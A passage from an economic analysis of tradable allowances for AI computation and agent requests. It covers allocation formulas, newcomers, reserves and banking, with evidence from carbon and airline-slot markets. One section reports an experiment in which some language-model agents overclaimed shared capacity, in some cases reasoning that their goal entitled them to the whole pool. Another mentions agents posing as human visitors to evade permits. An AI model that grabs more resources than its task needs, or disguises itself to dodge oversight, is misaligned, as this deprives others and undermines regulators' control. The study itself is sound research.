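Counting operations as output also fails to reward companies for using fewer operations per answer. Bornstein and Bedi praise the Chinese company DeepSeek for this kind of efficiency, which it achieves with models that use only some of their parts for each piece of text. Under the formula, a company that halved its operations per answer would get half as many allowances and have no surplus to sell. Only savings in power per operation produce a surplus, and those come largely from better chips and data centres, which big companies can most easily afford. Counting answers instead would help, except that a one-line reply and a day's work by an agent would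 each count as one.

Bornstein and Bedi consider equal allocations unfair because OpenAI, which has hundreds of millions of users, would have to turn some away if it received no more allowances than Harvey AI, a much smaller company. This argument overlooks trade, since OpenAI could buy allowances from Harvey AI and keep serving anyone whose use was worth the price. The equal split would cost OpenAI a great deal of money, but it would give small companies the new source of income that Bornstein and Bedi want for them.

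### Why computation falls in their model

Bornstein and Bedi also offer a proof that companies would compute less under their scheme. In their model, a company that carries out *x* operations suffers a loss of 1/*x*ᵏ from imperfect answers, where *k* sets how quickly more computation improves them. Each operation costs *a*. The company adds operations as long as the next one reduces the loss by more than *a*, so it stops at

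*x* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)).

Under the scheme, the company can sell the allowance for one operation at a price *b*. Every operation it carries out now costs it *a* + *b*, because it uses up an allowance that the company could have sold. It stops at

*x* = (*k*/(*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k*+1)).

With *k* = 1 and *a* = *b* = 0.01, use falls from 10 to 7.07.

The size of the company's allotment, *F*, does not appear in the result. A company with allowances for 5 operations and a company with allowances for 1,000 would both carry out 7.07. A tax of 0.01 per operation would have the same effect. The whole reduction comes from *b*, which Bornstein and Bedi assume rather than derive from the cap. They also plot a version in which *b* is the square root of *a*, which makes *b* equal to 0.1 here and reduces use to 3.02 even though the cap is no tighter.

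In a real market, the price must settle where purchases equal sales. If all companies are alike, none can buy while the others sell, so each uses exactly its allotment. The price is then *k*/*F*^(*k*+1) − *a*, or zero if that is negative. The table compares the two approaches for *k* = 1 and *a* = 0.01.

| Allotment per company | Use at the assumed price of 0.01 | Sales each company would want | Price that clears the market | Use at that price |
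|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.07 | −2.07 (a purchase) | 0.03 | 5 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0.01 | 7.07 |
| 8 | 7.07 | 0.93 | 0.0056 | 8 |
| 10 | 7.07 | 2.93 | 0 | 10 |
| 12 | 7.07 | 4.93 | 0 | 10 |

Bornstein and Bedi point out that a company with a large enough allotment gains from the scheme. With an allotment of 10, it would sell 2.93 allowances, and its total cost, including the loss from imperfect answers, would fall from 0.200 to 0.183. But if every company had an allotment of 10, all of them would want to sell and nobody would buy, so the price would drop to zero and computation would not fall.

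If companies differ, some will sell allowances. But the buyers pay what the sellers receive, so the companies as a group can't be better off than they were without a cap. A start-up can support itself by selling surplus allowances only while its rivals are short of them.

The proof also treats *F* as fixed, whereas the allocation formula makes it grow with the company's own computation. Let the formula give a company allowances for θ operations for every operation it carries out. It then has to buy only the missing 1 − θ, and it stops at

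*x* = (*k*/(*a* + (1 − θ)*b*))^(1/(*k*+1)).

With θ = 0.9, use is 9.53 instead of 7.07. With θ = 1, it is 10, the same as without the scheme. A company that needs a sixth less power than the benchmark has θ = 1.2, and its use rises to 11.18, more than without the scheme, because each further operation earns the company more allowances than it requires.

Bornstein and Bedi mention that the European Union uses a two-year average of output. Averaging would delay the effect without removing it. An extra operation this year would raise a company's allotment by half an operation in each of the next two years, so at θ = 1 and a steady price, the company would get back everything it had paid for the allowance.

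### Operators that move or hide

Bornstein and Bedi's main reason for free allocation is that AI companies might otherwise move to countries without a cap. They call this "AI leakage", the equivalent of carbon leakage in climate policy. They note that the carbon markets of the European Union, China, California and South Korea give allowances away for the same reason, although the European and Californian markets also auction many.

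Judging by their own figures, a modest price would probably not drive many companies away. Under a proposed data-centre tax they discuss, of $0.052 per kilowatt-hour, OpenAI would pay about $16 million a year on the 850,000 kilowatt-hours a day it uses to answer prompts. They value the chips needed to answer those prompts at $3.6 billion. No company would abandon its data centres to save so little, but it might build the next one elsewhere, and a tight cap could push the price far above the proposed tax.

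Free allowances also don't by themselves keep a company in the country. A company that may keep its allowances after leaving can move abroad and sell them all. To prevent this, the regulator has to make the allowances conditional on continued activity in the country, which turns them into a subsidy for each operation, as with θ above.

Leakage threatens Bornstein and Bedi's scheme because it would measure power at the data centre. The threat is serious for emissions, since a data centre that moves to a country with dirtier electricity does more harm than before. Measuring elsewhere may work better. Irwin and colleagues would charge their token tax at the point of sale, so it would capture value where people use AI, wherever the model runs. The portal has the same advantage because it counts requests as they arrive, so a foreign operator needs as many allowances as a domestic one.

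Some operators might stay where they are and operate in secret. The more a permit costs, the more an operator saves by evading it, so a strict cap on valuable technology could drive some of the activity underground, where nobody monitors it. But many operators will respond to a high price by doing less instead. *Redistributive Policies* adds that permits are harder to evade than taxes on existing machines because a company has to buy them before it builds anything, and harder still if it must build in closely monitored zones. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare to each other.

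These replies are convincing for robots and large computers but much less so for agents, which can run on private machines and pose as human visitors. Free allocation does little to discourage such disguise. If B disguises a thousand requests, it saves $3 whether it bought its allowances or got them free, because it can sell the ones it no longer needs. However, the agency can take away free allowances as a penalty. B's 3.75 million free allowances are worth $11,250 a day, while disguising a million requests would save it only $3,000.

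### Four agents sharing 100 units

The calculations above assume that operators and their agents respond sensibly to scarcity and prices. The Resource Commons experiment in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) offers preliminary evidence on whether language models do. Four agents shared 100 units of computing capacity. Each agent saw the needs and values of all four tasks and made a single request. If the requests exceeded 100 units in total, each agent received a share in proportion to its request. Some agents had the goal of serving their own task, and others had the goal of maximising the total value. The experiment ran 960 such rounds with four inexpensive models.

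Exaggerating requests is harmful under this rule. If four agents' tasks need 40, 30, 20 and 10 units, honest requests give every agent what it needs. If the first agent asks for 100 instead, it receives 62.5, which is 22.5 more than it can use, and the other three get less than two-thirds of what they need.

In some rounds, the software reduced every request above 30 to 30 without telling the agents the limit. In others, the agents knew the limit. Abdullah X counted how often agents that needed less than 30 asked for exactly 30. When agents served their own task, the count rose from 0 of 256 under the hidden limit to 7 of 256 under the visible one. When they pursued the total value, it rose from 2 to 16. Adding an instruction to request only what the task needed brought both counts to zero.

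A few agents, then, treated a limit as a target. Free allowances might have the same effect if agents used their whole allotment just because they had it, when a careful operator would have sold part of it. Agents made this mistake in at most 6% of these decisions, so the effect would be small, and a one-sentence instruction might remove it.

Abdullah X also compared several rules for one model, GPT-4.1 Mini, when its goal was total value. The rule closest to an allowance price was congestion pricing, a charge for using a crowded resource.

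| Rule | Mean efficiency (1 is best) | Overclaiming (0 is none) |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.825 | 0.639 |
| Hidden cap of 30 | 0.958 | 0.022 |
| Visible cap of 30 | 0.903 | 0.071 |
| Visible cap and instruction to request only what is needed | 0.930 | 0 |
| Congestion pricing | 0.968 | 0.036 |

Without a cap, the same model did far better when each agent looked after its own task, with an efficiency of 0.997 and no overclaiming. Some of the agents told to maximise the total reasoned that this goal entitled them to request enough capacity for the whole group. Several did so at once, and the capacity went to the wrong tasks.

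These comparisons cover one model in 24 situations, and Abdullah X made them after seeing the main results. Congestion pricing's lead over the hidden cap is too small to rank the two. Each situation lasted a single round, so the agents could not learn from a bad outcome. Operators can now use much stronger models than these four.

The experiment capped each of the four agents separately at 30 units, which adds up to 120, more than the capacity, and the agents could not trade. When their tasks require 40, 30, 20 and 10 units, this cap leaves the largest task 10 units short while 10 units of capacity sit idle. If each agent instead had 25 tradable allowances, the two with small tasks could sell a total of 20 to the two with large ones, and every agent would have enough for its task.

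## How new operators and agents get allowances

If four agents hold 25 allowances each and share 100 units of capacity, no allowances are left for a fifth. Most of the evidence below comes from carbon markets and airports, which have long had to make room for newcomers. No operator has yet entered a market for agent activity, so the effects on the portal are calculations.

### Three ways that demand can grow

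A new operator can enter, an existing operator can add agents, or the whole population can grow. Suppose that operator C arrives at the portal. It wants only to read records, and it values its *x*-th million daily requests at 8 − *x* dollars per thousand. With the cap still at 10 million, the market clears when

(10 − *p*) + (6 − *p*) + (8 − *p*) = 10, so *p* ≈ 4.67.

If A adds agents instead, its demand grows only if they bring new work. The portal counts requests, so spreading the same lookups over twice as many agents doesn't change demand. But if the new agents would request as many records as the old ones at every price, A's demand doubles to 20 − 2*p*.

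| Event | Price ($ per thousand) | Who uses the 10 million allowances |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | A 7 million, B 3 million |
| C enters | 4.67 | A 5.33 million, B 1.33 million, C 3.33 million |
| A doubles its agents and their work | 5.33 | A 9.33 million, B 0.67 million |
| A second operator like A and a second like B enter | 5.50 | The two like A 9 million, the two like B 1 million |

The total is fixed, so the price rises until operators give up enough requests to stay within it. In every case, B loses the largest share of its own requests because they are worth the least in dollars.

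### What C pays, and to whom

C's 3.33 million allowances cost it about $15,600 a day. If the agency auctions the allowances, the public receives this money. If the agency grandfathered them, C has to buy 0.92 million from A and 2.42 million from B. The next table shows each party's daily gain after payments.

| Arrangement | A ($) | B ($) | C ($) | Agency ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering, before C | 43,250 | 15,750 | – | 0 |
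| Grandfathering, after C | 43,389 | 18,389 | 5,556 | 0 |
| Auction, before C | 24,500 | 4,500 | – | 30,000 |
| Auction, after C | 14,222 | 889 | 5,556 | 46,667 |

C gains the same amount under either method, but its arrival affects the incumbents differently. Under an auction, A and B together lose almost $14,000 a day because C bids up the price of allowances. Both gain under grandfathering because they already own allowances, which C makes more valuable. They therefore have a reason to welcome C, but they may refuse to sell to it if it competes for their customers.

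### Whether free allowances keep newcomers out

Free allocation to past users doesn't create a barrier to entry through the running cost of requests, although Schwartz counts it as a barrier. Every thousand requests costs A $4.67, just as it does C, because A could have sold the allowances it used. Free allowances therefore give A no reason to charge its customers less than C does.

If C faces a barrier, it comes from the wealth that free allowances give A. A's 6.25 million free allowances are worth about $29,000 a day, or $10.6 million a year, regardless of how well A runs its business. That income could cover A's losses from a price war or a failed product, while C has to pay for its allowances from its first day.

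How much money C needs to start depends on how long an allowance lasts. If allowances last a day, C needs $15,600 in the morning and can earn it back by night. If the agency has given out permanent shares of the cap, C has to buy a third of the cap outright. That share saves its owner about $5.7 million a year, so an incumbent that can borrow at 5% would value it at roughly $114 million, while a start-up whose investors expect 15% would value it at $38 million. They would never agree on a sale, so C would have to rent allowances for as long as it stayed in business. Airlines face similar prices. Oman Air reportedly paid Air France-KLM $75 million for one take-off and landing slot at Heathrow, according to Fortune's *Coronavirus is forcing airlines to fly more ‘ghost flights’* (2020).

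Newcomers may also pay more to trade. The Environmental Protection Agency designed the market in lead for petrol partly to help small refineries, yet Schwartz reports that small and new refineries faced higher transaction costs there. For the smallest operators, paperwork could cost more than allowances. An operator sending 1,000 requests a day would spend about $1,700 a year on allowances at C's price. By comparison, Bornstein and Bedi cite an estimate that companies spend up to $35,000 a year complying with the European Union's AI Act.

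Their own scheme would exempt companies that use less than a set amount of computation. This is probably the easiest rule on newcomers, but the cap wouldn't cover exempt use. If the portal exempted everyone who sent up to 1,000 requests a day, 10,000 exempt operators could add another 10 million requests a day, and some of those operators might be A under other names.

*AI 2040: Plan A* would auction its permits, so a new company would pay the same price as an existing one. The existing company would keep the machines it had already built. But if production grew at the plan's maximum rate of fourfold a year, each year's output would be three times that of all earlier years combined, so the advantage of having started earlier would soon become small.

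### Reserves for newcomers

A regulator that gives allowances away can hold some back for operators that arrive later. The European carbon market started 2021 with 331.3 million allowances in such a reserve, according to the European Commission's *The functioning of the European carbon market in 2024* (2025). That was about 12% of the free allowances planned for existing plants through 2025.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/331* (2019), as amended in 2024, defines an incumbent for 2026 to 2030 as a plant that had its emissions permit by 30 June 2024. A plant permitted after that date may apply for free allowances, but it must submit independently verified data for the first calendar year after it begins normal operation. A year is a short time in the life of a steelworks, but an operator of agents could grow tenfold or close before it had a year of data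 to submit.

Existing plants use the same reserve when they expand or shrink. If a plant's average output over two years differs from its original level by at least 15%, the regulator adjusts its free allowances. National authorities received over 3,900 applications a year between 2021 and 2024, about three times as many as before. These adjustments have not strained the reserve, because output fell during the pandemic and the energy crisis. For 2021 to 2025, they reduced free allowances by a net 173.7 million. A similar reserve for AI agents would probably come under more strain, because the number of agents is unlikely to fall.

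A reserve of fixed size runs out in a growing market. Under the British carbon market's rules, described in *Free Allocation*, the regulator hands out the reserve until none is left, so whether a newcomer receives free allowances depends on when it applies.

A larger reserve helps later arrivals but wastes allowances until they arrive. If the portal's agency held back 2 million of its 10 million allowances and no newcomers arrived, the price would be $4, A and B would make 8 million requests, and the total value would fall from $59,000 to $52,000 a day. Once C arrived and received the 2 million for free, it would need to buy only 1.33 million more, and its bill would be $6,200 instead of $15,600. The agency can avoid most of the waste by auctioning whatever newcomers haven't claimed by the start of each day.

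Governments may also put unused allowances to other uses. In June 2026, Bloomberg's *EU Designs €30 Billion Carbon Market Tool to Avoid Permit Deluge* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the European Commission planned to finance industrial projects with 400 million allowances from the new entrants' reserve and another buffer. The Commission's formal proposal followed in July. A&O Shearman's *The revision of the EU Emissions Trading System* (2026) confirms the 400 million figure, gives 2028 to 2030 as the period of use, and describes the law as still under negotiation.

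For agents, the worst problem may be existing operators posing as new ones to get free allowances. A could register a new company to claim allowances for 2 million requests, which would be worth $9,300 a day. This would take little more than a new account, whereas the European rules tie each allocation to a physical plant with its own permit, which is hard to fake.

### Selling short-lived allowances often

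If every allowance expires at midnight and the agency auctions the next day's supply, C can enter on any day on the same terms as A and B, because nobody has an old allotment to draw on. The European market holds auctions nearly this often, with 221 in 2024, although its allowances do not expire overnight. Schwartz cites American radio spectrum as a market that auctions opened. Companies that wanted a licence once had to go through costly and uncertain hearings at the Federal Communications Commission, but auctions let them buy one.

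A regulator can also use an auction to let newcomers into a market where incumbents already hold all the rights. In 2011, the Federal Aviation Administration agreed to let Delta and US Airways swap landing slots on the condition that some of the slots be auctioned to small and new carriers.

With daily auctions, nobody knows tomorrow's price. C's arrival raises A's cost per request by 56% overnight, and if A has promised its customers a fixed fee for the year, it may lose money on every lookup. To reduce this risk, the agency could sell 7 million of each day's allowances a year ahead and the other 3 million on the day. A and B could then buy most of what they need in advance, and C could still buy allowances when it arrives. Anyone who had bought ahead would profit from C's arrival, as under grandfathering, but would at least have paid for the allowances.

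### Use it or lose it

If incumbents keep their allotments from one period to the next, a regulator can reclaim what they don't use and offer it to newcomers. Busy airports do this with landing slots. An airline that uses a slot less than 80% of the time over a six-month season risks losing it to a rival, according to Hetzner (2022) in *Airlines square off with the EU and one another over ‘ghost flight’*. An airline that meets the threshold has first claim on the slot in the next equivalent season. AirlineFYI's *Airport Slot Allocation* notes that newcomers compete for the remaining slots and, at busy airports, typically get a small fraction of what they request.

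The rule gives airlines a reason to run flights that hardly anybody wants to take. Kösters, Meier and Sieg call these slot-rescue flights in *Effects of the use-it-or-lose-it rule on airline strategy and climate*. A Finimize article reports that Lufthansa admitted to 21,000 empty flights in the winter of 2021–22, including those of its subsidiary Brussels Airlines, to keep its slots. The Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, adds in *End airline slot giveaway to lower fares, improve consumer choice* that many airlines use smaller planes than they need to. It proposes letting airlines buy and sell slots openly instead.

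British figures fit the explanation less well. According to Fortune (2022), about 2,000 international flights left five British airports almost empty in the last three months of 2021. Britain had suspended the rule during the pandemic and brought it back that October with a threshold of 50% instead of 80%, yet the monthly number of such flights did not change. If airlines flew them mainly to protect slots, the number should have changed with the threshold. SlashGear's *Do Airlines Really Fly Empty 'Ghost Flights' Just To Hold Slots?* reports the airlines' reply that some empty flights move planes into position or carry cargo. Lufthansa's admission is better evidence of the motive, but it covers only one company in an exceptional winter.

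On the portal, such a rule could harm the newcomer it was meant to help. Suppose B keeps its daily 3.75 million free allowances only if it uses 80% of them itself, which is 3 million. Before C arrives, B makes exactly 3 million requests anyway. Afterwards it would prefer to make 1.33 million and sell the rest, but selling that many would cost it an allotment worth $17,500 a day. B therefore goes on making 3 million requests, and the price for the others settles where

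(10 − *p*) + (8 − *p*) = 7, so *p* = 5.5.

C now pays $5.50 instead of $4.67 and gets 2.5 million allowances instead of 3.33 million. Its gain falls from $5,556 a day to $3,125, and the total value of all requests falls by about $2,100.

The agency could fix this by counting an allowance as used no matter who uses it, so that B could sell to C without risk. But if demand collapsed and nobody wanted to buy, B would still have a reason to waste its allowances to protect its future allotment. An airline that flies empty planes to keep its slots has to pay for fuel and a crew. B could send a million pointless lookups for almost nothing, and the agency would struggle to tell them from real ones. Wasteful use is therefore likely to be more common among agents than among airlines. Daily auctions avoid this problem because there is no future allotment to protect.

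### A free allowance for every new agent

The most generous rule would give each new agent the same free allotment as existing agents. As agents are added, the agency must then either issue more allowances in total or reduce each agent's allotment. For example, if 1,000 agents have 10,000 allowances each and another 1,000 arrive, the agency can raise the total from 10 million to 20 million or cut every agent's allotment to 5,000. A reserve for new agents doesn't avoid this tradeoff, because the agency fills it by giving the first agents less.

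Cutting everyone's share keeps the cap intact, but it rewards operators for registering agents they don't need. If A owns 600 of the first 1,000 agents and creates another 1,000 that do nothing, its share rises from 60% to 80%. B will do the same. The day's allowances are worth $30,000 at a price of $3 per thousand, so if an idle agent costs 10 cents a day to keep registered, many competing operators could keep adding agents until there were 300,000. Each agent would then receive 33 allowances, worth 10 cents, and operators would be spending about as much on idle agents as the free allowances are worth. The allotment should therefore not depend on the number of agents an operator runs.

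Basing allowances on past output avoids giving them to idle agents but leaves out the newest operators. With the two-year average that Bornstein and Bedi mention, a company at the benchmark would receive nothing in its first year. In its second year, while it was trying to grow, it would receive allowances for half of its first year's computation.

### A cap that grows with the population

The agency could instead let the total rise, say by 5 million allowances for each new operator. The price would then stay at $3 as long as half the newcomers resembled A and half resembled B, and existing operators would not have to cut their use. The next table compares this with a fixed cap. The last column shows the best total if delays grow gradually, with a marginal harm of *Q* − 7 dollars per thousand requests as before.

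| Operators of each kind | Price under a fixed cap of 10 million ($) | Total under a cap of 5 million per operator (millions) | Best total (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5.50 | 20 | 12 |
| 3 | 6.67 | 30 | 12.9 |
| 10 | 9.00 | 100 | 15.5 |

The growing cap guarantees only an average of 5 million requests per operator. It no longer keeps the total within what the portal can serve, which was the reason for having a cap. Schwartz describes the same choice in a proposed market for antibiotic prescriptions, where a regulator could limit the total number of prescriptions or only the number per patient. Only a limit on the total keeps it from rising when demand grows.

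A fixed cap has a drawback too. Once there are three operators of each kind, the price is above $6 and those like B stop using the portal altogether. If they are legal-aid charities, the cap limits traffic by shutting them out. The best cap rises with the number of operators, because more of the waiting requests are valuable, but it rises slowly. With two operators of each kind, the best cap yields a net gain of $73,500 a day, compared with $71,000 for a cap left at 10 million and $33,500 for one that doubled with the number of operators. An agency that can't keep recalculating the best cap would do much better to keep its cap fixed than to raise it in proportion to the number of operators.

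New capacity, such as more servers, is a better reason to raise a cap than a larger population. So is an expansion of what the cap covers. The European cap on power stations, industry and shipping fell from 1,386 million allowances in 2024 to 1,185 million in 2026, regardless of how many plants opened. But the European Commission included about 2.4 million extra allowances for 2026 because the market was to start counting methane and nitrous oxide from ships. Ships were already emitting these gases, so the extra allowances did not permit more pollution. Similarly, if the portal's agency ended an exemption for small operators that together sent a million requests a day, it could raise the cap by a million a day without adding traffic.

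## Saving allowances and borrowing from the future

An unused allowance for the portal expires at midnight. Most pollution markets let firms save unused allowances for a later period (banking), and some also let firms use a later period's allowances early (borrowing). Each allowance has a vintage, which is normally the first year it was meant to cover. Banking lets a firm use an allowance of vintage 2026 to cover activity in 2028, and borrowing lets it use an allowance of vintage 2028 to cover activity in 2026. An expiry date sets the last period in which an allowance can be used.

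Economists have studied these rules closely since the 1990s, and three pollution markets show how strongly the rules can affect prices. No one has tried them on agents, so the results for the portal are again calculations.

### Why the price rises at the rate of interest

Suppose the portal's agency issued yearly allowances instead of daily ones, enough for an average of 10 million requests a day in each of two years. A's demand is weak in the first year, when its *x*-th million daily requests are worth 7 − *x* dollars per thousand, and strong in the second, when they are worth 13 − *x*. B's *x*-th million are worth 6 − *x* dollars per thousand in both years. Without banking, the price per thousand requests is $1.50 in the first year and $4.50 in the second.

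If the agency allows banking, anyone can buy allowances at the low price and keep them for the strong year. This raises the first year's price and lowers the second's until holding an allowance earns no more than the interest on the same money. At an interest rate of 5%, the second price is 1.05 times the first. Both years' requests must also add up to both years' allowances:

(13 − 2*p*₁) + (19 − 2*p*₂) = 20, so *p*₁ ≈ 2.93 and *p*₂ ≈ 3.07.

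Operators make 7.15 million requests a day in the first year and 12.85 million in the second. The requests they give up are worth $2.21 per thousand on average, and the ones they add are worth $3.79.

Rubin (1996) worked out the general case in *A Model of Intertemporal Emission Trading, Banking, and Borrowing*. When firms can move allowances freely in both directions, the price rises at the rate of interest. If it rose faster, everyone would buy allowances to hold, and if it rose more slowly, everyone would sell. The same reasoning applies to oil in the ground, where economists call it Hotelling's rule. If the regulator bans borrowing and firms have no saved allowances, the price can rise more slowly or even fall, because nobody can use later allowances early. If the strong year had come first, the price would have been $4.50 and then $1.50.

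Interest hardly matters over a few days, since a yearly rate of 5% is about 0.013% a day. If operators could bank their daily allowances and foresee demand, the portal's price would therefore stay almost constant, and the cap would act much like a fixed charge.

### When private timing is not the best timing

Operators move requests to when they are most valuable to the operator, ignoring how the harm varies over time. *Bankable permits for the control of environmental pollution* (Kling and Rubin, 1997) found that firms free to choose when to pollute will often pollute too much early on and too little later.

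Suppose demand on the portal is at its ordinary level in both years and operators may borrow allowances. Paying later saves interest, so they make 10.15 million requests a day in the first year and 9.85 million in the second. The harm from a request is the same in both years, so 10 million in each would be better. Kling and Rubin's remedy is for operators to earn interest on the allowances they save and owe it on those they borrow. Hasegawa and Salant (2015) explain in *The Dynamics of Pollution Permits* that, at a 5% rate, a firm that banks one permit gets back 1.05 permits a year later, and a firm that borrows one owes 1.05. The portal's price would then stay at $3, and operators would make 10 million requests a day in both years.

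Swings in demand can cause much larger losses. With the usual marginal harm of *Q* − 7 dollars per thousand, a strict cap of 10 million loses $750 a day in each of these years. Ignoring interest, banking produces the same totals as a $3 charge (7 million and 13 million) and loses $3,000 a day. If marginal harm rose more gently, as 2 + *Q*/10, the best totals would be 7.5 million and 12.5 million. Banking would then lose $75 a day, compared with $1,875 under the strict cap.

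This matches Yates and Cronshaw's result, summarised by Hasegawa and Salant, that under certain conditions trading across time is worth allowing only if marginal harm rises less steeply than the marginal cost of cutting back. In *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, Williams (2002) finds that banking is generally not the best policy if harm depends only on the current rate of pollution. Either a charge or a separate cap for each period does better, although banking may be the next best choice where a charge is politically impossible. If harm comes from accumulated pollution, banking usually helps, because a ton this year does nearly the same damage as a ton next year.

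A regulator could also adjust the rate at which allowances from one period exchange for those of another. Leiby and Rubin (2001), in *Intertemporal permit trading for the control of greenhouse gas emissions*, show that the right total number of allowances and the right exchange rate together produce the best timing of emissions. But the regulator must know how the harm will change to calculate that rate. As Hasegawa and Salant report, Leiby and Rubin concede that a regulator that knew this much might prefer to issue the right number of allowances for each period and forbid banking.

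### The sulphur dioxide bank

American power stations used banking heavily in the acid rain market, which did not allow borrowing. From 1995 to 1999 the market covered mainly the dirtiest plants, and in 2000 a much tighter cap took effect for nearly all fossil-fuel plants. *The Efficiency and Robustness of Allowance Banking in the U.S. Acid Rain Program* (Ellerman and Montero, 2005) reports that firms saved 11.65 million allowances in the first five years, 30% of those issued. They cut emissions about twice as much as the early cap required, and used 3.7 million of the saved allowances between 2000 and 2002.

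Many observers, including Ellerman and Montero, had thought this bank was too large. Analysts had expected allowances to trade at about $250 a ton, but the price fell below $70 in early 1996. Cheaper rail transport had already led plants to switch to low-sulphur coal, and some firms had built expensive cleaning equipment they turned out not to need. To check whether the bank was too large, Ellerman and Montero calculated how many allowances firms should have saved, given the coming cap, interest rates and the expected growth of emissions. With an interest rate of 4% and emissions growing by 0.65% a year without the programme, the bank they calculated closely matched the real one until 1999.

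The match is less impressive than it looks, because other plausible rates produce noticeably larger or smaller banks. Firms also used up their savings more slowly after 1999 than the model predicted, drawing 1.25 million allowances from the bank in 2000 instead of 1.71 million. Ellerman and Montero suggest that firms had come to expect higher emissions or a tighter cap, but could not observe those expectations. Their results still show that the bank was not wildly excessive, and why the early misjudgement of emissions did little damage to it. The best bank at the end of 1999 would have been between 11.1 and 12.1 million allowances even if emissions without the programme had been 20% higher or lower than estimated. Ellerman and Montero warn that this stability came from features unique to the acid rain market.

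Banking brought the cuts forward but also delayed full compliance with the tighter cap. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, report that yearly emissions did not fall to the long-term target of 8.95 million tons until 2007.

Saved allowances can lose their value when the rules change, as these did. In 2005 the government announced a stricter programme that would accept them, and the price passed $1,200 a ton. On 11 July 2008 a court struck the programme down, and the price fell from $315 to $115 in a day. By the 2012 auction it was $0.56. The rules for agents would probably change more often, since the regulator would have to correct risk weights and add capacity. An operator that expected the agency to double the portal's servers next month would not save any allowances for later.

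### The European collapse of 2007

The European carbon market began with a trial period from 2005 to 2007, and firms could not carry allowances from it into 2008. Ellerman and Joskow (2008), in *The European Union's Emissions Trading System in perspective*, compare the price of trial allowances with the price of allowances for the next period, 2008 to 2012:

| Date | Trial allowances | Allowances for 2008–12 |
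|---|---|---|
| Before the emissions reports of April 2006 | Over €30 | About €30 |
| After the reports | About €15 | About €20 |
| September 2006 | Over €15 | About €20 |
| March 2007 | Near zero | About €20 |

The reports showed that emissions were lower than traders had expected. Both prices fell, so the ban on banking cannot fully explain the April 2006 drop. The plants' published accounts showed a surplus of 81 million allowances for 2005 and 39 million for 2006, out of about 2.1 billion issued each year. The true surplus was larger, because governments were still holding back some allowances.

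The surplus was modest, but under the ban it had no later use. If firms could have kept trial allowances for 2008, nobody would have sold one for a few cents when it could replace an allowance worth €20. The generous cap therefore created the surplus, and the ban let the price of trial allowances fall to almost nothing. *European Carbon Prices and Banking Restrictions* (Alberola and Chevallier, 2009) also reports statistical evidence that French and Polish decisions to forbid banking contributed to the low prices. The ban did have the advantage of keeping the surplus from loosening the cap in the years when the European Union had to meet its Kyoto Protocol commitments.

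The portal could have a small version of this collapse every evening. If operators still held 600,000 allowances at eleven o'clock but wanted to make only 400,000 more requests, the price would drop to zero. If they held too few, the price could rise sharply.

### The Los Angeles spike of 2000

RECLAIM, a market that began in 1994, covers gases that cause smog in greater Los Angeles. It has no banking or borrowing as such, and a permit can cover emissions only within its own twelve months. However, firms belong to two overlapping yearly cycles and can use permits from either, which Hasegawa and Salant's survey describes as a limited ability to bank and borrow.

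In 2000 the price of permits for nitrogen oxides rose roughly tenfold. California was short of electricity, and old gas-fired power stations in the area ran far more than usual. The cap had also been shrinking every year and had just fallen to the level of actual emissions. Firms had held more permits than they needed in the market's early years, but those had expired, so firms had no saved permits to soften the shortage that the extra demand and falling cap caused.

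Banking would have lowered the price by letting power stations emit more over the same city in the same months. Smog harms people while it is in the air, so the price spike alone does not show that the restriction was a mistake. A price ceiling would have required the same choice between cheaper permits and cleaner air.

### Two quiet days and a busy one

Suppose the portal's agency lets operators bank their daily allowances. On two quiet days A's *x*-th million requests are worth 7 − *x* dollars per thousand, and on the third day they are worth 16 − *x*. If operators see the busy day coming, the price is the same on all three days:

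(13 − 2*p*) + (13 − 2*p*) + (22 − 2*p*) = 30, so *p* = 3.

The agents make 7 million requests on each of two quiet days and save 3 million allowances each day. On the third day they use the usual 10 million allowances plus the 6 million they saved. The portal can serve only 12 million requests a day, so it fails, even though the agents average exactly 10 million requests a day and have an allowance for every request.

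The portal cannot save unused capacity from quiet days for a busy one. Banking allowances is safe only if reducing activity now leaves room for more later. Unrestricted banking is therefore unsuitable for server outages and other harms that occur when the current rate of activity passes a threshold. It is also a poor choice for delays that grow quickly with traffic.

A court with a backlog is different. Suppose 2,000 claims are waiting, the court decides 1,000 a month, and operators have allowances for 1,000 a month. If they file 700 claims in January and 1,300 in February, the backlog falls to 1,700 and then returns to 2,000, the same as if they had filed 1,000 each month. But if the court starts with no backlog, it sits idle for part of January, and 300 claims are waiting at the end of February. The agency could therefore allow banking as long as the backlog is long enough to keep the judges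 busy.

Timing matters even less for harms that never go away, such as leaked medical files. An operator could safely save the unused part of a budget for leaks, as long as that budget never refills. For the electricity that agents use, whether to allow banking depends on the purpose of the cap. Banking is reasonable if the cap is meant to limit carbon dioxide, which builds up over decades. In climate simulations by Fell and colleagues that Hasegawa and Salant review, a cap with banking did about as well as a tax in the first 10 to 20 years. A cap meant to prevent blackouts should not allow banking, because the grid has to carry the load at each moment.

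### Expiry dates, discounts and hourly limits

A regulator can allow some banking and limit the surge it makes possible. The simplest way is an expiry date, but even a short one may not be enough. Suppose each allowance lasts one extra day. Operators would use their oldest allowances first, so on the second quiet day they would use the 3 million left from the first day and 4 million new ones. They would carry the other 6 million into the busy day and, with that day's 10 million, could still make 16 million requests. An expiry date would stop the bank from growing indefinitely. After ten quiet days at 7 million requests, operators would hold 10 million saved allowances instead of 30 million.

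A discount makes each saved allowance count for less. In the market for nitrogen oxides in the eastern United States, firms had to surrender extra permits when they used saved ones above a set threshold. If a saved allowance on the portal covered only half a request, operators would save allowances only when they expected the price to at least double. The price would be $2.50 on the quiet days and $5 on the busy one. Operators would save 2 million allowances on each of the two quiet days, which would cover 2 million extra requests in total and bring the busy day to exactly 12 million. A discount reduces surges but cannot rule them out, because after three quiet days the busy day would reach almost 12.6 million requests.

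A separate limit on use can restrict how many requests operators make on the busy day, however many allowances they have saved. If the portal admits no more than 500,000 requests an hour, they can make at most 12 million that day. Because operators know this, they save only a million allowances on each quiet day.

The table compares these rules, using the gradual harm of *Q* − 7 dollars per thousand and leaving out the cost of an outage. The best totals are 9 million on each quiet day and 12 million on the busy one.

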